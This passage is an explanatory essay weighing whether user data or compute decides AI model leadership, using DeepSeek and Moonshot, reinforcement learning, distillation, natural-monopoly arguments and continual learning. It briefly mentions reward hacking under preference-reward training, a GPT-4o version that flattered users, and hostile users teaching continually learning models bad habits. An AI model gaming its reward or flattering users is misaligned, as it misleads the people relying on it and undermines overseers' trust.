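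In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. In February 2026 it listed 26 scientific problems for the programme to work on. The order gave the department until 21 August 2026 to show that the platform worked on at least one problem. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the department met that deadline or how much data outside researchers can use.

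Charitable money may arrive faster than government money. In 2026, Biohub, a research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, launched an open-source platform for simulating biology. By October it had raised $1.8 billion in backing for the work, according to pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026). That is more than 150 times what the UK promised OpenBind.

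## Strong models from labs with few users: testing data against compute

Weather models get their data from public instruments rather than users. Makers of chatbots and coding assistants do learn from their users, and if that feedback decided who leads, companies with few users should fall far behind. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot offer a rough test of this. Both built strong general-purpose, open-weight models despite having far fewer users than OpenAI.

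### DeepSeek before its app took off

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares open and closed models. It gives V3 an average score of 94.1 out of 100 across four tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5.

The DeepSeek app came out only on 11 January 2025, after V3. People downloaded it about 285,000 times from 13 to 19 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, that month, the app grew to 22 million daily users by 31 January, compared with ChatGPT's 53 million, according to TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025).

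Most of DeepSeek's users therefore arrived after it had trained the models that made it famous. But it already had some user data, since a few of R1's training questions came from people who had agreed to share theirs.

### Training on answers that software can check

Reinforcement learning needs no users if software can check the answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first turned V3 into an experimental model called R1-Zero. The model worked on problems such as mathematics questions with known answers and programming exercises with tests. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

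R1-Zero tried each problem 16 times, and the training method scored each attempt against the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

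R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each, and made about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for US school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek needed chips and a large collection of problems for this training, but it did not need customers.

A program cannot check whether an answer is helpful, so for R1 itself DeepSeek also trained a reward model. DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It found that too much training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

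Moonshot has since applied reinforcement learning much more widely. On its Kimi website, the company attributes the gains of its K3.1 Pro model to using much more computing power for this training, across "hundreds of downstream domains". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

Users still help a company decide which tasks to train on. If thousands of accountants ask a chatbot to reconcile two spreadsheets and then complain about the result, its maker knows to train it on more tasks of this kind. A company without those users has to guess which tasks to add or pay experts to tell it.

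### Moonshot's smaller audience

Moonshot's Kimi chatbot once had more than 20 million monthly users. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that the number fell by 55% to about 9 million by the end of 2025, as DeepSeek gained users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users two months later.

Moonshot kept improving its models despite this loss, releasing Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. By May, DeepSeek's app had 130 million monthly users in China, according to TechNode (2026). Moonshot had fewer users, but in December K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index that combines many tests, which suggests that the number of users does not decide a model's quality.

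K2.5 is a better test than K3.1 Pro because Moonshot's audience grew again during 2026. More than 70% of its new users after the launch of K3 came from outside China. DeepSeek's later models are a poor test because the company has had a large audience since early 2025.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It counts the days between each open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score on the index. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95, and K3.1 Pro was 64 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The gap then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. K3.1 Pro's score was then 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

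Other measures give longer gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates 6 to 18 months.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score more than it improves everyday work. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, whereas Raschka's figures are lower for the latest Kimi models.

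Tests may also fail to measure what users value. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. User feedback may improve the qualities that tests miss. For example, when Singh and colleagues trained a small model on Arena data, it won many more comparisons without gaining general knowledge.

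Release dates also understate the lead, because a closed model may exist for months before the public can use it. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Laboratories that release models 64 days apart can therefore be much further apart in development.

Cloutier and colleagues also find that open models now catch up faster. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, an open model took 8.5 months to match the first of them. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period, but they base this on only three periods and chose the tests for each one themselves.

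These results count against the strongest version of the data argument. OpenAI had roughly a hundred times as many users as Moonshot in early 2026 but was only months ahead. The results are compatible with a weaker version, in which user feedback accounts for some of that lead and some of the quality that tests don't measure.

### What distillation contributes

A company with few users can also benefit from its competitors' user feedback by distilling their models, which means training its own model on their answers. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model R1, using its outputs to train several smaller models. A company that distils a competitor's model gets some of the benefit of the competitor's spending on chips and experts, and of what the competitor learned from users. If Claude explains a tax form clearly because Anthropic trained it on people's complaints about earlier explanations,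 a model trained on Claude's answers can learn to explain the form clearly without its developer collecting any complaints.

China Money Network's *China's Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) reports more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude in a dispute involving the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These figures fit an accusation against the three companies. The article presents them as the victims, which makes little sense because Claude is Anthropic's model. How the companies have responded is unconfirmed.

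Sixteen million exchanges is about as many queries as ChatGPT received every 20 minutes in March 2025. But a company that distils a model can choose its questions, for example by asking only about hard programming problems, and it can use every answer. Ordinary users ask many easy questions and rarely say whether the answers were good.

Distillation therefore weakens the test. If much of Kimi's quality came from Claude's answers, Moonshot's success would show that a company can use the results of other people's feedback, not that feedback is unimportant. The figures above don't show how many of the exchanges came from Moonshot or how much its models gained from them. Distillation cannot explain R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics during reinforcement learning, because that training rewarded the model's own correct answers.

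Even if distillation explains much of these labs' success, it makes a lead based on user data less lasting, because competitors can train on the answers a company's model gives customers even when the company keeps its conversations secret. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, and others work out how it was done and copy it.

### Chips and training costs

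DeepSeek and Moonshot lacked computing power as well as users. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, contrasts this with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at firms such as Google, Meta and ByteDance.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and earlier research, including failed experiments. It is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run, but far below the cost of building a company that can do it.

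*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek used about an eleventh of that chip time, mainly because V3's design was more efficient. In an interview quoted in the paper, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

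Moonshot has run short of chips for serving customers too. After K3 came out, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to keep its computing power for existing ones, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. The shortage limited how many users Moonshot could have, and so how much feedback it could collect.

These statements suggest that compute was a tighter limit than data, but neither company is a neutral source. DeepSeek has an interest in opposing export controls, and a company may not know what it would have learned from users it never had.

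The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with each model's score on Epoch's index of general capability, shown in the last column.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

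Kimi K2.5 scored close to GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order of the last four models is uncertain. Epoch also calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the difference in compute is large enough to remain despite these uncertainties.

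Neither more compute nor more users guarantees a better model. Amazon runs some of the world's largest data centres, yet by Raschka's measure its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. Better methods can make up for a shortage of compute or users, at least for a company that is following others.

Export controls are also now a weaker test of what happens without good chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. The model performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic models from February. Meituan has plenty of data about meals from its delivery customers, but this data was probably of little use for teaching the model to write code.

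### The dispute over natural monopoly

Whether general-purpose AI is a natural monopoly depends on its costs as well as its data. Economists write the condition as:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of production, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two firms would produce to supply the total, Q. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may fit this description, because training a model is very expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They also expect a data loop. Narechania's best argument is that the first product in a market gets recent, relevant data from real customers before any competitor does.

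Maurice Stucke, a law professor and former US Justice Department antitrust lawyer, and Ariel Ezrachi base a similar warning on the history of the large technology companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is concerned about data scarcity. AI companies have already used much of the public internet for training, so exclusive data from a firm's own users may become more valuable as the rest runs out.

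Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject both the cost argument and the data argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. Both also have roles at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

They argue that followers can catch up cheaply, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost about $100 million, so at that rate an equally good model would have cost about $16 million when DeepSeek's V3 appeared 21 months later. V3 was a better model, and DeepSeek's figure for it was $5.6 million, although that covers only the final training run.

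Goldstein and Salib add that each increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before. The earlier model of error and data shows why this helps followers, if D stands for compute instead. At a hypothetical α of 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the reducible error by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore build a model that is nearly as good. The leader's advantage matters more where small differences in error decide whether a product is useful, as with Mobileye's driver-assistance systems.

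They also argue that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They assume a leading model costs roughly $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run, against OpenAI's expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025. When most of the cost comes from serving customers, a second company wastes less by training its own model.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that "user data is, to a first approximation, irrelevant." Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which depends on good tasks and reliable ways to check answers. They think that additional user data helps less and less, and beyond some point probably makes models worse. They cite the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, but this is weak evidence because training on user ratings was only one of several changes in that update.

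A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, by Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, relies more on the record of competition. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had been far ahead a year earlier. Like Varian, Abbott and Marar add that new companies can get data in many ways. They also quote Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the ICLE, who argue that because firms use data to improve their products, calling data a barrier to entry comes close to calling competition itself a barrier.

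That argument is strongest when any competitor could get similar data by spending a similar amount. It is weaker for feedback, which comes only from a product's own users.

The evidence from DeepSeek and Moonshot supports the sceptics on model quality. Judge Mehta's finding that Google's user data had given Gemini no proven advantage also supports them, though it mainly concerned searches. But good models have not been enough to win over most chatbot users. By Abbott and Marar's own figures, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both used OpenAI's models, together held 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025, more than a year after the 17 laboratories had passed GPT-4. Habit, brand and distribution may explain this better than data does, as they partly do in search.

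Open models have done better with businesses, which can switch models more easily. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI handled for developers at the end of March.

Goldstein and Salib think a few leading firms with some market power may even be desirable, because the profits they earn until followers catch up reward them for innovating. This depends on followers catching up, which may take longer if leading companies prevent distillation or Chinese companies stop releasing their best models openly.

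### Models that keep learning after release

Most general-purpose models stop learning when their training ends. A chatbot with memory can look up notes about a user, but its parameters stay the same until its maker releases a new version. In continual learning, a model's parameters keep changing as people use it. Such a model could work out how to fill in an unfamiliar form for one customer, then fill it in correctly for others later that day.

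This would make the number of users matter more. Suppose a government changes a tax form on 1 January, a model needs 100 examples to learn the new version, and the form comes up once in every 100,000 tasks. A large company whose agents carry out 50 million tasks a day would encounter the form 500 times a day, while a small company with 100,000 tasks a day would encounter it once.

| | Large company | Small company |
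|---|---|---|
| Time to collect 100 examples | About 5 hours | 100 days |
| Customers get the fix, if models change every three months | Late March | Late June |
| Customers get the fix, if models learn continually | 1 January | Mid-April |

With updates every three months, the small company is three months behind. Continual learning helps both companies, but it gives the large one a working product on the first day, while the small one has nothing useful for most of the tax season. The feedback loop also becomes much faster, because customers who switch to the large company in January provide the examples for the next problem.

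Copying would be less effective too. A company that distils the leader's model gets the knowledge in the model at the time it answered, and by the time the copy is ready, the leader has learned from several more weeks of work. This matters most where knowledge goes out of date quickly. In long-established subjects such as algebra, a three-month-old copy is almost as good as the original.

A small company might avoid the delay by reading the new form's instructions and generating 100 practice cases with software that checks the sums. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again in work that software cannot simulate well. They imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. Even then, they doubt that the amount of data would be the main limit, because the model would still need a good way to tell success from failure.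 A company could also pay electricians to provide that feedback instead of relying on customers.

Continual learning faces other obstacles. A model that learns new skills can lose old ones, and hostile users could teach it bad habits. It could also reveal one customer's secrets to another. Safety tests run before release would be less informative about a model that has since changed.

The clearest public example of training on live use in 2026 is Cursor, which retrains its coding agent on users' reactions every few hours and has reported small gains. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that closed laboratories may pull ahead of open ones by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. It is unconfirmed whether any leading company has trained a general-purpose model this way on a large scale. Moonshot reported its gains from simulated tasks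 in October, so training without live use was still producing clear improvements late in the year.

Open-weight companies have a particular disadvantage if continual learning works. When a business runs Kimi on its own computers or through Fireworks, Moonshot doesn't see what the model got wrong. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, but programmers' reactions to Composer go to Cursor. Even if hundreds of millions of people used Moonshot's models, it would learn only from those who use its own services. The firms that adapt open models would collect the rest of the feedback, each in its own line of work. A hospital or an accounting firm could end up with a better model for its purposes than the company that trained the original.
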